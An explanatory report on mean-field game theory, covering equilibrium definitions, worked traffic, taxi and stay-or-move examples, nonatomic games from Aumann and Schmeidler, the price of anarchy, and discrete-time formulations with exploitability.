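# Mean-field games: how large populations of players are modelled, and what a mean-field Nash equilibrium is

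## What is a mean-field game, and what must one know to follow it?

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of a very large number of small, similar players, each acting in her own interest. Each player responds to the distribution of the whole population, meaning the share of players in each position or taking each action, rather than to particular individuals. No single player is large enough to change that distribution. Cardaliaguet (2021), in *A short course on Mean field games*, traces the theory to papers by Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions from around 2005, and to related work done independently at about the same time by Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines. Researchers have since applied it to crowds, traffic, financial markets and power grids.

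Suppose drivers cross a city every morning by either a motorway or an old road. The motorway takes 20 minutes when it is empty and 40 when everyone is on it, and the time rises in proportion to the share of drivers who use it. The old road always takes 35 minutes. A driver who wants to arrive early needs to know only the share of drivers on the motorway, not who they are. The model therefore keeps the distribution of drivers across the roads and ignores their identities. Lacker's *Mean field games and interacting particle systems* (2018) models route choice on a whole road network in the same way. The travel time on each road rises with the fraction of the population on it, and a driver's total time is the sum of the times along her path.

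A model can describe the players by their distribution alone, without tracking who is who, only under two assumptions, which Laurière (2025) distinguishes in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*. Homogeneity means that all players have the same cost function and the same rules of movement, though they may start from different places. A toll that only lorries pay would break this assumption. Anonymity means that a player's costs and movements depend on the others only through their distribution, which would not hold for a driver who wants to stay behind her brother's car. Laurière considers the two assumptions a significant restriction for many applications, and surveys models that loosen them, such as those with several populations or with one player who has more influence than the rest.

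Economists had studied infinite populations since the 1960s. Their models typically label each player, for example with a number between 0 and 1. When the models include randomness, the theorist has to handle a continuum of separate random variables, which is technically awkward. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning in Mean Field Games* that a mean-field game needs no such labels. Since all the players are alike, it is enough to study one representative player facing the distribution of everybody else.

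### Why a hundred players are harder than a continuum

Suppose 100 players each occupy one of 10 states, where a state is whatever about a player matters for her future, such as the district she is in. There are 10^100 ways to place them all. If every player can see where all the others are, a full plan for one player has to name an action for each of these arrangements, and how good each action is depends on the plans of the other 99, which are just as large. Faster computers do not help much with plans of that size. Laurière notes that, even setting aside the size of the plans, results in complexity theory show that computing an exact equilibrium is very hard in general.

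If players are anonymous, so that only the headcount in each state matters, the number of cases falls from 10^100 to about 4.3 trillion, the number of ways to split 100 identical players among 10 states. That is still unmanageable, and the rest of the reduction comes from letting the number of players go to infinity. A distribution over 10 states takes nine numbers, since the shares sum to one. More importantly, the randomness in individual players' outcomes averages out. Unless some shock hits everybody at once, the distribution follows a fixed path through time, called the population flow, which a player can treat as known in advance. Her plan then needs an action only for each of her own states at each time, which makes 500 entries over 50 time steps.

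### Nash equilibrium, exact and approximate

The players' choices depend on one another, so "the best choice" means nothing until one says what the others are doing. Game theory deals with this through the Nash equilibrium, a list of strategies, one per player, from which no player can lower her own cost by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. Write J_i for the cost of player i and a₁, …, a_N for the strategies of the N players. The list is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative b,

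J_i(a₁, …, a_i, …, a_N) ≤ J_i(a₁, …, b, …, a_N).

Many authors have players maximise a payoff instead, but a cost is only a payoff with its sign reversed.

Two drivers choose between two identical roads, each of which takes 10 minutes for a lone driver and 20 if both choose it. One driver on each road is a Nash equilibrium, because a driver who switched would double her travel time. Both drivers are using a pure strategy, meaning one definite action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution from which the player draws her action, and some games have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for any pair of definite choices, at least one player would want to change hers, and the only equilibrium is for both to play each option with probability one third. Cardaliaguet remarks that pure-strategy equilibria seldom exist, whereas mixed-strategy equilibria always do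 when the strategy sets are compact (closed and bounded sets of numbers, for example) and the costs vary continuously.

A game is symmetric, or anonymous, if swapping the players' names along with their strategies changes nothing else. Cardaliaguet proves that such a game always has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same mixed strategy. The two drivers are in such an equilibrium when each picks a road by tossing a fair coin. If one driver does this, the other driver averages 15 minutes on either road, so neither can do better by choosing another way. They would each take only 10 minutes on different roads, but they would have to agree on who takes which road, and players in an anonymous crowd can't do that.

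Mean-field theory also relies on a weaker notion, the ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. In an example from Lacker, with the sign changed to give a cost, N players each pick a number between 0 and 1, and a player who picks a has a cost of −a times the average of all the picks. If everyone picks 0, every player's cost is 0. A player who switches to 1 raises the average to 1/N and lowers her cost to −1/N. The all-zero profile is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, but it is a (1/N)-Nash equilibrium, and with a million players no one can gain more than a millionth by leaving it. The only exact equilibrium is for everyone to pick 1. If a player's cost instead depends on the average of the *other* players' picks, her switch no longer changes that average, and all-zero becomes an exact equilibrium too.

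### The crowd as a distribution

With finitely many players, the crowd's distribution is the empirical distribution

μ^N = (1/N)(δ_{x₁} + … + δ_{x_N}),

where x_j is the state of player j and δ_x is a point mass, the distribution that puts all its weight on x. Five drivers, three on the motorway and two on the old road, give the motorway weight 0.6 and the old road 0.4. If one driver leaves the motorway the weights become 0.4 and 0.6, a shift of one fifth.

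When one of N players moves, a weight of 1/N shifts from one place to another in the distribution. Among the 10,000 drivers in the opening example, a driver who joins the motorway raises its share by 0.0001 and its travel time by about an eighth of a second. This effect is small enough for her to ignore, so a mean-field game has her take the distribution as given. Chance has a larger effect. If each of the 10,000 drivers chose a route by tossing a fair coin, the number on the motorway would typically differ from 5,000 by about 50, an error of half a percentage point in its share. That error shrinks like 1/√N, more slowly than the influence of one player, which shrinks like 1/N.

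To say that the empirical distribution approaches a limit, one needs a distance between distributions. Comparing shares place by place works badly when places form a continuum. If one crowd stands entirely at kilometre 5 of a road and another entirely at kilometre 5.01, they share no occupied point, yet for practical purposes they are the same crowd. The Wasserstein distance treats them as close. It is the average length each member of the first crowd has to travel to form the second, using the rearrangement with the least total travel. Here it is 0.01 km. (Cardaliaguet calls this version the Monge–Kantorovich distance and reserves Wasserstein's name for the one that averages squared lengths, which gives long journeys more weight.) A tiny share of the crowd can still add noticeably to the distance if it is far enough away. If one driver in a thousand stands 1,000 km away while the rest stay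 at kilometre 0, the distance from a crowd wholly at 0 is 1 km. It is still 1 km if one driver in a million stands a million kilometres away.

Two facts about this distance recur throughout the theory. Lacker shows that when one player switches actions, μ^N moves by at most C/N, where C is the greatest distance between any two actions. If players draw their states independently from the same distribution μ, then μ^N converges to μ with probability one, provided μ does not put too much weight on distant states.

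### Choosing over time

Most mean-field games unfold over time, and following these requires some terms from optimal control, the theory of a single decision-maker acting under uncertainty. At each time t, the player is in a state x and takes an action a. A policy π specifies her action, or the probability of each action, in every state at every time. The transition probability p(y | x, a) is the chance of landing in state y after taking action a in state x, and in a mean-field game it too may depend on the distribution. The value function u_t(x) is the lowest expected cost she can achieve from time t onward, starting from state x.

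The player computes u from the end. At the final time there is nothing left to decide. One step earlier, she weighs each action's immediate cost f against the value of wherever it is likely to take her, and so on back to the start:

u_t(x) = min over a of [ f(x, a, μ_t) + Σ_y p(y | x, a) u_{t+1}(y) ].

This works because the past matters only through the present state. Cardaliaguet writes that in the continuous-time version, the controller can forget the past trajectory and remember only her position.

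A small example with invented numbers shows the procedure. A taxi driver works in the centre or the suburb of a town at times 0, 1 and 2. At each time, her wait for a fare is ten minutes multiplied by the share of taxis in her district. Between times she may try to change district. Each attempt counts as one extra minute of waiting and succeeds with probability 0.8. She expects the centre to hold 50% of the taxis at time 0, 80% at time 1 and 30% at time 2.

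| Time | Share in the centre | Least cost from the centre | Best action there | Least cost from the suburb | Best action there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 3 | none | 7 | none |
| 1 | 0.8 | 11 | stay | 6.8 | move |
| 0 | 0.5 | 13.64 | move | 11.8 | stay |

The table follows the order of the calculation from top to bottom. For example, at time 1 in the suburb, staying costs 2 + 7 = 9, while moving costs 2 + 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.8. Although the two districts are equally crowded at time 0, a driver who starts in the centre should leave at once because of a crowd that will form later, and come back at time 1.

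But this forecast is wrong if all the drivers believe it. Everyone who starts in the centre tries to leave, four fifths of them succeed, and nobody comes the other way, so at time 1 the centre holds 10% of the taxis instead of 80%. Informally, a mean-field Nash equilibrium is a forecast that comes true when everyone acts on it.

In continuous time, the standard model of a moving player's position X is the controlled diffusion dX = α dt + σ dW. The player chooses her velocity α, usually with a penalty that grows with her speed, but she can't control the noise σ dW. Here W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate time intervals are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance equal to the length of the interval. In a short time dt, the player moves α dt by choice, plus a random amount with standard deviation σ√dt. With α = 3 and σ = 2, a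 time step of 0.01 brings a deliberate move of 0.03 and a random one of around 0.2, so over short times her movement is mostly noise. Over 100 units of time, the deliberate part is 300 and the random part is around 20.

### Particles and players

The name comes from physics. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, chose it "by analogy with Statistical Mechanics and Physics", where a mean-field model replaces the countless pushes that a particle receives from its neighbours by the average effect of them all. Lacker gives a version that one can solve by hand. Each of N particles feels a pull toward the average position X̄ of all the particles, plus its own independent noise:

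dX^i = k(X̄ − X^i) dt + σ dW^i, with k > 0.

When the N equations are averaged, the pulls cancel because deviations from an average sum to zero. X̄ then moves only by the average of N independent noises, which vanishes as N grows. In the limit, X̄ therefore stays at its starting value m, each particle drifts toward the constant m, and the particles no longer influence one another. Physicists and probabilists call this emerging independence propagation of chaos. In more general models, the limiting particle's motion depends on the probability distribution of its own position, and its equation is a McKean–Vlasov equation.

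The analogy is limited because particles obey a law of motion that the physicist writes down in advance, whereas the players' motion results from optimisation. Cardaliaguet and Delarue (2022) stress this difference in *Selected topics in mean field games*, calling it "seemingly innocuous" but saying that it makes the mathematics dramatically harder. A particle's next step depends on where the particles are now, so one can compute the whole future by running the equations forward. A player's next step depends on where she expects the crowd to be later, as the taxi driver's did, so the theorist must solve her problem backward from the end and the crowd's movement forward from the start, using each solution as input to the other.

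People in real crowds seem to look ahead. In experiments that *Modeling of obstacle avoidance by a dense crowd as a Mean-Field Game* (2024) aims to simulate, a cylindrical intruder passed through a dense group of standing people, about 2.5 to the square metre in one run. They stepped aside well before it reached them, accepted more crowding at its sides, and moved back to less crowded space once it had passed. An earlier paper, *Pedestrians in static crowds are not grains, but game players* (2022), reports that existing models in which people at most dodge imminent collisions fail to reproduce key features of this behaviour, while a minimal mean-field game reproduces them. This is good evidence that the pedestrians anticipate, but weaker evidence that they play a Nash equilibrium, since some cruder rule for looking a few seconds ahead might produce a similar pattern.

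## What does it mean to be in equilibrium with a crowd?

In a one-shot game every player acts once, at the same moment, so the population flow shrinks to a single distribution μ over the set A of possible actions. A player who chooses action a when the population distribution is μ pays F(a, μ), and the function F is the same for everybody. Lacker defines a mean-field Nash equilibrium of this game as a distribution that puts all its mass on the actions that are best against that same distribution. In terms of costs,

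μ({a in A : F(a, μ) = min over b of F(b, μ)}) = 1.

Here μ is both the crowd that players respond to and the crowd that their responses produce.

In the earlier example, drivers choose between the motorway, which takes 20 minutes when empty and 40 when full, and the old road, which always takes 35. If 90% of them use the motorway, it takes 38 minutes, and the drivers on it would rather be on the old road. If half use it, it takes 30 minutes, and the drivers on the old road would rather switch. Both roads take 35 minutes only when three quarters of the drivers use the motorway. The equilibrium is therefore 0.75 on the motorway and 0.25 on the old road, and every trip takes as long as it would without the motorway.

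In equilibrium, all the actions in use have the same cost, and unused actions cost at least as much. Suppose people choose where to stand along a riverbank to watch fireworks above the point 0, and the cost of standing at x is x² plus the density of the crowd there. Cardaliaguet solves a family of games of this kind. The equilibrium density in this example is λ − x² wherever that is positive and zero elsewhere, with λ ≈ 0.83 so that the total mass is one. Everyone stands between −0.91 and 0.91 and has a cost of 0.83. Nobody stands at x = 1, where the cost would be 1.

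### The same condition as an inequality

Proofs and algorithms often use an equivalent condition:

∫ F(a, μ) μ(da) ≤ ∫ F(a, μ) ν(da) for every distribution ν on A.

The left side is the average cost in the population. The right side is the average cost of a player who draws her action from ν while the crowd stays at μ.

To see that the two conditions are equivalent, let c be the lowest value of F(·, μ). No average of costs can fall below c, so the right side is at least c for every ν. If μ puts all its mass on the lowest-cost actions, the left side equals c and the inequality holds. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds, and let ν put all its mass on one lowest-cost action. The right side is then c, so the left side is at most c. Since every action costs at least c, μ must give no mass to actions that cost more than c. It's enough to test the inequality against single actions, because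 with μ fixed, the average cost of a distribution over actions can't be lower than the cost of the lowest-cost action in it.

With 90% of drivers on the motorway, the left side is 0.9 × 38 + 0.1 × 35 = 37.7 minutes. The old road takes 35 minutes, so the inequality fails by 2.7 minutes. The gap between the left side and the best alternative is the exploitability of μ, which is zero exactly at equilibrium. *Primal--Dual Kullback--Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (2026) uses the same inequality to define equilibrium in games that unfold over time, with a player's expected cost over the whole period in place of F.

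### Shares of players, or one player's lottery

The equilibrium of 0.75 and 0.25 can be interpreted in two ways. Three quarters of the drivers may take the motorway every day while the rest never do, or every driver may choose her road at random each morning, taking the motorway with probability 0.75. In a finite population, traffic is the same each day in the first case but fluctuates in the second. In a continuum, the fluctuations average out, so travel times are the same in both cases.

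The choice of reading makes no difference to an individual driver, since both roads take 35 minutes and so does any lottery between them. This is also a weakness of the lottery reading, because an indifferent driver has no reason to use the probability 0.75 rather than 0.2. If the shares are fixed instead, no one has to randomise, but the equilibrium does not determine who takes which road. *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* replaces each player of a finite game with many identical copies and uses the shares reading, so a "mixed strategy" there records how many copies choose each action and is explicitly not a lottery.

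Large populations can therefore have equilibria in which nobody randomizes, even in games where small populations can't. Two people playing rock-paper-scissors have no equilibrium unless they randomize. But if a continuum of people play, and each person's cost is her average result against the whole population, there is an equilibrium in which a third of them always play rock, a third always play paper and a third always play scissors.

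### Traders, commuters and labels

The idea of a player too small to affect the outcome came to this theory from economics. Economists who wrote about perfect competition assumed that no trader could influence prices, yet they used models with finitely many traders, in which each has some influence. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, instead modelled the traders as the points of the interval from 0 to 1, so that no single trader can influence prices. Each starts with a bundle of goods and may exchange it.

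Aumann compared two notions of a stable outcome. An allocation of goods is in the core if no group of traders could make all its members better off by trading only among themselves. It is a competitive equilibrium allocation if, at some set of prices, each trader holds the best bundle she can afford. Aumann proved that the two sets of allocations coincide when there is a continuum of traders. Every competitive equilibrium allocation is in the core even when the number of traders is finite. If a group could do better on its own than under such an allocation, each member's new bundle would have to cost more than she could afford at the equilibrium prices, since otherwise she would have bought it already. The group's new bundles would then be worth more in total than the goods its members started with, which is impossible if they only redistribute those goods. The continuum is needed for the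 converse, because in finite markets the core usually contains other allocations as well.

Aumann's traders form coalitions, so his theorem is not about Nash equilibrium. *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (Schmeidler, 1973) extended the theory to players who act separately. According to *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler, 2020), the problem came from Schmeidler's moonlighting on a team that advised on transport in Tel Aviv. The paper's standard example is commuters who choose a bridge or tunnel into the city.

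In Schmeidler's model the players are again the points of an interval, and they may have different payoff functions. A strategy profile is a function that assigns an action to each point. The share of players who choose an action is the total length of the set of points assigned to it. Schmeidler proved that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists if there are finitely many actions and each player's payoff depends on the others only through these shares.

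Labelling the players by points of an interval can leave their payoffs undefined, a problem Lloyd Shapley pointed out to Schmeidler in the early 1970s. Some subsets of an interval are so irregular that they have no length. If the players decide independently, those who choose the tunnel could form such a set, and then the share in the tunnel, which determines everyone's payoff, does not exist. The usual remedy is to allow only profiles for which the lengths exist (the measurable ones). But a measurable function is continuous outside a set of arbitrarily small length, so this makes players with neighbouring labels tend to act alike, although nothing in the game connects them.

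Andreu Mas-Colell's *On a theorem of Schmeidler* (1984) replaces the function from labels to actions with a joint distribution of players' payoff functions and actions. The distribution is an equilibrium if it puts all its mass on pairs in which the action is best for a player with that payoff function. Existence is then easy to prove, and *A Link between Sequential Semi-anonymous Nonatomic Games and their Large Finite Counterparts* (2015) notes in its survey of the literature that it holds for any compact metric space of actions, not only finite sets. When all players share one cost function, as in the basic mean-field game, only the distribution of actions, μ, remains.

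Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues think that Shapley's objection still applies to Mas-Colell's version. They instead assign a weight to every set of players, however irregular. These weights are guaranteed to add up only for finitely many sets at a time, and some games then have no exact Nash equilibrium. They prove that an ε-Nash equilibrium still exists for every ε > 0. The objection makes little practical difference for the games in this report, because μ itself is the object of study and does not have to be constructed from individual labels.

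### What a player of zero mass takes for granted

Aumann used a continuum because one can integrate over it, and changing a function at a single point leaves its integral unchanged. The population distribution μ is an integral of this kind. In a continuum, a player who switches actions moves a mass of zero instead of 1/N, so μ stays exactly the same. Her cost still changes, because F depends on her action a as well as on μ.

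This changes the equilibria of Lacker's game, in which a player who picks the number a has a cost of −a times the average pick. With N players, everyone picking 0 was only a (1/N)-Nash equilibrium. In the continuum, the average stays at 0 when one player switches, so every action has cost 0 for her and everyone picking 0 is an exact equilibrium. The only other equilibrium is for everyone to pick 1.

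Formally, the population must have no atoms, where an atom is a player (or an indivisible block of players) with positive mass. Aumann gives General Motors as an example of a trader that violates this requirement, and suggests representing markets with such traders by a mixture of a continuum and a few significant individuals. Players are counted by separate decisions rather than by people, so if a navigation company chooses routes for a tenth of a city's drivers with all of them in mind, it is one player with mass 0.1 in the model.

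A player who has little influence on μ must also have little influence on costs. Suppose a million votes are split evenly between two candidates. One more vote shifts the shares by less than a millionth but decides the election, because the cost jumps when a candidate's share passes one half. In a continuum model no single vote ever matters, so the model is wrong about the tied case however large the electorate is. Cardaliaguet and Lacker exclude such jumps by assuming that F varies continuously with μ.

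Finally, the players have to know μ. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues find this assumption implausible for a game people play only once, but less so for commuters, because traffic is regular from day to day and everyone needs to guess the same distribution. Even regular traffic may not be enough if drivers see only part of it. Suppose each driver observes only her own travel time, and all believe 90% of the city is on the motorway. They expect the motorway to take 38 minutes, so they all take the old road, which takes 35 as they predicted. In fact the motorway is empty and would take 20. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player responds optimally to a belief that her own observations never contradict. It isn't a mean-field Nash equilibrium, because the old road is not a best response to the true μ.

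### Pigou's two roads

An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. In the standard example, which goes back to the English economist Arthur Pigou, drivers choose between two roads to the same destination. The first always takes one hour. The second takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it.

As long as x is below 1, the second road is faster, and anyone on the first would gain by switching. The only equilibrium is therefore x = 1: all the drivers take the second road, and all spend an hour on it. Now let a planner assign the drivers. The average travel time is

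(1 − x) · 1 + x · x = 1 − x + x²,

which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the drivers still need an hour and the other half need 30 minutes, so nobody is worse off than in equilibrium and half are much better off. Yet the arrangement would not survive free choice, since each driver on the first road could save half an hour by changing to the second.

The difference comes from the delay that drivers impose on one another. When a small group joins the second road, each member spends x hours there and adds a total of x hours to the trips of the drivers already on it. The group's members count only their own travel time. With a toll worth half an hour on the second road, both roads would cost a driver the equivalent of one hour at x = 1/2, so the planner's split would be an equilibrium. But the drivers would be no better off than before unless they got the toll money back.

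In the notation of the one-shot game, the two problems differ in what varies:

- In the mean-field game, a player minimises ∫ F(a, μ) ν(da) over ν with μ fixed, and in equilibrium ν = μ is a solution.
- In mean-field control, a planner minimises ∫ F(a, μ) μ(da) over μ, which changes both the actions and the crowd that determines their cost.

With everyone on Pigou's second road, every ν gives the player an average of one hour, so she gains nothing by switching. The planner can do better because she moves all the drivers at once. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction for problems over time. The controller accounts for how her policy changes the distribution, while the representative player optimises against a given population flow. They also use the term mean-field control for some problems without a population, such as that of an investor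 who dislikes variance, so that her objective depends on the distribution of her own possible returns. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which trains thousands of agents to maximise their joint welfare, likewise attributes the gap between the best common policy and the mean-field Nash equilibrium to externalities.

The price of anarchy measures this gap. Carmona, Graves and Tan (2018), in *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games*, define it as the average cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest average cost that a planner can achieve. It is never below 1, because the planner could always impose the equilibrium. In Pigou's example it is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. The same calculation for other pairs of roads gives quite different values:

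| Roads | Share on the second road in equilibrium | Average time in equilibrium | Share on the second road under a planner | Average time under a planner | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour; x hours | 1 | 1 hour | 0.5 | 0.75 hours | 1.33 |
| 35 minutes; 20 + 20x minutes | 0.75 | 35 minutes | 0.375 | 32.2 minutes | 1.09 |
| 1 hour; x¹⁰ hours | 1 | 1 hour | 0.79 | 0.28 hours | 3.51 |
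| 1 − x hours; x hours | 0.5 | 0.5 hours | 0.5 | 0.5 hours | 1 |

The third pair has such a high price of anarchy because the second road takes almost no time to drive until it is nearly full. Keeping a fifth of the drivers off it cuts its travel time from an hour to about five minutes. The ratio grows without limit as the power of x increases. In the last pair the roads are identical, so selfish drivers divide themselves as a planner would, and the price of anarchy is 1.

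The word "worst" in the definition of the price of anarchy matters when there are several equilibria. Suppose each player picks a number a between 0 and 1 and has a cost of 2 − am, where m is the average pick. Everyone picking 0 and everyone picking 1 are both equilibria, with costs of 2 and 1 per player. A planner would choose the second, so the price of anarchy is 2 even though the planner's solution is also an equilibrium.

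Carmona and colleagues compute the price of anarchy for continuous-time games in which the crowd may affect a player's movement as well as her cost. When one player considers a different policy, the distribution in the equation for her position stays fixed, because everyone else keeps the same policy. When the planner considers a different policy, the distribution changes too, so the position follows a McKean–Vlasov equation. For models with linear movement and quadratic costs, they solve the player's and the planner's problems explicitly and find a necessary and sufficient condition for the ratio to equal 1.

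## How is a mean-field Nash equilibrium defined in discrete time?

In a game that lasts for several periods, each player responds to the whole population flow, and the moves of all the players together produce that flow. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, give the standard model. With costs in place of their rewards, it consists of:

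- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions;
- a horizon T, so that players act at times 0, 1, …, T − 1 and the game ends at time T;
- an initial distribution μ_0 of the players over the states;
- transition probabilities p(y | x, a, μ_t), which may depend on the population distribution;
- a cost c(x, a, μ_t) each time a player acts, and a final cost g(x, μ_T).

Players may randomise, so a policy π is a set of probabilities π_t(a | x). Guo and Laurière also let costs and transitions depend on the population's joint distribution over states and actions. A market model needs this if the price depends on how many traders are buying, since buying is an action. The definition stays the same, with this joint distribution in place of μ_t.

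### One recursion forward, one backward

If everyone uses the policy π, the population flow follows from μ_0 by

μ_{t+1}(y) = Σ_x Σ_a μ_t(x) π_t(a | x) p(y | x, a, μ_t).

Each term is the share of the population that is in state x at time t, takes action a and lands in y.

In Guo and Laurière's epidemic model, p depends on the population distribution μ_t. People are either susceptible or infected, and they choose between socialising and keeping their distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a susceptible person who socialises catches the disease with a probability equal to the infected share, that one who keeps her distance never does, and that an infected person recovers with probability 0.5 at each step. If everyone socialises, an infected share I becomes 0.5I + (1 − I)I at the next step. A share of 10% grows to 14%, while a share of 20% grows to 26%, less than twice as much, because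 fewer people are left to infect. If p did not depend on μ_t, doubling a group would double its contribution to the next distribution.

The second recursion is the backward calculation from the taxi example, for a given flow (μ_t):

u_T(x) = g(x, μ_T),

u_t(x) = min over a of Q_t(x, a), where Q_t(x, a) = c(x, a, μ_t) + Σ_y p(y | x, a, μ_t) u_{t+1}(y).

Q_t(x, a) is the cost of taking action a in state x at time t and behaving optimally afterwards. A policy is a best response to the flow if, in every state that a player using it can reach, it gives positive probability only to actions with the lowest Q_t.

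### Optimality and consistency

Write J(π; μ) for the expected total cost of a player who uses π while the population follows the flow μ = (μ_0, …, μ_T). The policy π and the flow μ form a mean-field Nash equilibrium if they satisfy two conditions:

- Optimality: J(π; μ) ≤ J(π′; μ) for every policy π′.
- Consistency: μ is the flow that the forward recursion produces from μ_0 when everyone uses π.

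Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. The backward recursion computes a best response to any flow, and the forward recursion computes the flow of any policy. The taxi drivers in the earlier example satisfied optimality but not consistency, because their best response to the forecast made the forecast wrong.

The same μ appears on both sides of the optimality condition. A player who switches to π′ changes her own path but still faces the flow that the others produce with π, even at later times, because nobody reacts to her deviation. In a repeated game with a few players, threats to punish anyone who deviates can sustain many equilibria. Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2019), in *Discrete Mean Field Games*, point out that this threat disappears in a continuum of players, since the population can't see one player's deviation.

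Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2016), in *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*, regard mean-field games as single-agent control problems with a constraint on the distribution of the agent's state, and conclude that they "are not games in the strict sense". This describes the mathematics well, but the constraint accounts for the other players. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, identify the game-theoretic part as the requirement that the population's policy be optimal against the mean-field flow it induces.

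### Stay or move

There are two locations, L and R, and all players start at L. Each player either stays or moves to R at a cost of 0.2, then incurs a further cost equal to the fraction of players at her own location. Here T = 1, c is 0.2 for moving and 0 for staying, and g(x, μ_1) = μ_1(x). A policy is determined by one number p, the probability of moving.

If everyone moves with probability p, the forward recursion puts a fraction 1 − p at L and p at R. Staying then costs 1 − p and moving costs p + 0.2. The two costs are equal, at 0.6, when p = 0.4.

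Optimality holds at p = 0.4 because staying, moving and any lottery between them all have cost 0.6 against this flow. Consistency holds because the flow has 60% of players at L and 40% at R, as happens when everyone moves with probability 0.4. Always staying is also a best response to this flow, but it is not an equilibrium policy, since if everyone stayed, all players would be at L. There is no other equilibrium. If p were below 0.4, moving would have a strictly lower cost and every player would move, and if p were above 0.4, every player would stay.

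The whole population is at L at time 0 whatever p is, but the cost of staying can be anything from 0 to 1. A player therefore can't work out the cost of an action from the current distribution alone. Makkar and colleagues prove this in general by constructing a two-step model in which two flows have the same current distribution but different later ones, so the same action in the same state has different values.

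Definitions differ slightly in what they require in states that nobody occupies. Guo and Laurière average a player's cost over the initial distribution, so the policy may choose any action at R at time 0, where there are no players. Więcek (2023), in *Multiple-Population Discrete-Time Mean Field Games with Discounted and Total Payoffs*, requires the policy to be optimal from every starting state. If players at R could move to L for 0.2, his definition would also require a player who started at R to stay there, at a cost of 0.4 instead of 0.8. Both definitions give the same equilibrium flow in this example.

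### Exploitability

Let μ^π be the flow that results when everyone uses π. The exploitability of π is

Expl(π) = J(π; μ^π) − min over π′ of J(π′; μ^π).

The first term is what players pay when everyone uses π, and the second is the least that one of them could pay by deviating alone. As in the one-shot game, the difference is zero exactly at equilibrium. In the stay-or-move game it takes these values:

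| Probability of moving | Cost of staying | Cost of moving | Average cost | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.595 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At p = 0, a player who deviates by moving to the empty R lowers her cost from 1 to 0.2, which is the cost of moving. At p = 1, everyone has a cost of 1.2, and a player who deviates by staying at L lowers hers to 0. These savings depend on the frozen flow, which stays the same when one player deviates. With ten players, the deviator at p = 0 would put a tenth of the population at R, so she would save 0.7 instead of 0.8.

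Exploitability does not measure how well the population does. When players move with probability p = 0.45, the average cost is slightly lower than in equilibrium, but each player who moves could save 0.1 by staying. Exploitability is also an average over players, so some players could save more than its value. At p = 0.3, the 70% who stay could each save 0.2 by moving and the rest could save nothing, so the exploitability is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

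Over several periods, exploitability splits into the mistakes made at each step:

Expl(π) = Σ_t Σ_x Σ_a μ_t(x) π_t(a | x) [Q_t(x, a) − u_t(x)],

where Q_t and u_t come from the backward recursion against μ^π, and μ_t is that flow's distribution at time t. The bracket is the extra cost of taking action a in state x and then behaving optimally. Guo and Laurière derive this identity from the theory of linear programming for a single decision-maker, and it applies here because the flow is fixed.

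For example, suppose players in the stay-or-move game act twice, incur a cost for their location after each action, and always stay. Each player's total cost is 2, whereas moving at once would give a total of 0.2, so the exploitability is 1.8. Staying at time 0 accounts for 1.0 of this, because the lowest total cost after staying once is 1.2, achieved by moving next. Staying again at time 1 accounts for the other 0.8. At an equilibrium every term in the sum is zero, so no part of the population takes an action that it could improve on.

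### Adding up costs over time

A finite horizon is natural when the game has a known end, such as a rush hour. If the game has no end, the total cost may be infinite, and there are two common ways around this. In a discounted game, a player minimises the expected value of

Σ_t β^t c(x_t, a_t, μ_t), with β between 0 and 1,

so costs count for less the later they come. In an average-cost game, she minimises her long-run cost per period.

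Which of these a model uses can change the equilibrium. Suppose players in the stay-or-move game can move at any time, in either direction, and pay for their location after each of T periods. If a fraction p move at the start and nobody moves later, those who stayed pay T(1 − p) and those who moved pay 0.2 + Tp. These are equal when

p = 1/2 − 0.1/T,

and no player then gains by moving later, because fewer payments would remain to recover the 0.2. The share who move is 0.4 with one payment, 0.45 with two and 0.49 with ten. In the endless discounted game with β = 0.9, the payments at times 1, 2, 3 and so on have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the share is 1/2 − 0.1/9, or about 0.489.

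With average costs, the 0.2 no longer matters, because a single payment averages to zero over infinitely many periods. A split of 0.489 is therefore not an equilibrium, since a player at L could save about 0.022 in every later period by moving once. A half-and-half split is an equilibrium, but so is a flow in which everyone stays at L for a thousand periods before half of them leave, because those periods do not affect the average either. So average costs suit questions about long-run behaviour but are of little use for studying how a population gets there.

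Więcek also covers games with a total cost, in which each player adds up her costs without discounting until she reaches a state that represents death, and a newborn player replaces her. The total stays finite if lives are short enough on average. This model suits a firm that eventually goes out of business better than a model that discounts costs over an infinite horizon.

### Stationary and time-varying equilibria

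If the game never ends, a stationary equilibrium can be defined as a distribution μ̄ and a policy π that both stay the same over time. The policy π is a best response when the population stays at μ̄ forever, and the population stays at μ̄ if it starts there and everyone uses π. Więcek also defines a time-varying equilibrium, which has a policy for each time and a flow (μ_t) that starts from the given μ_0.

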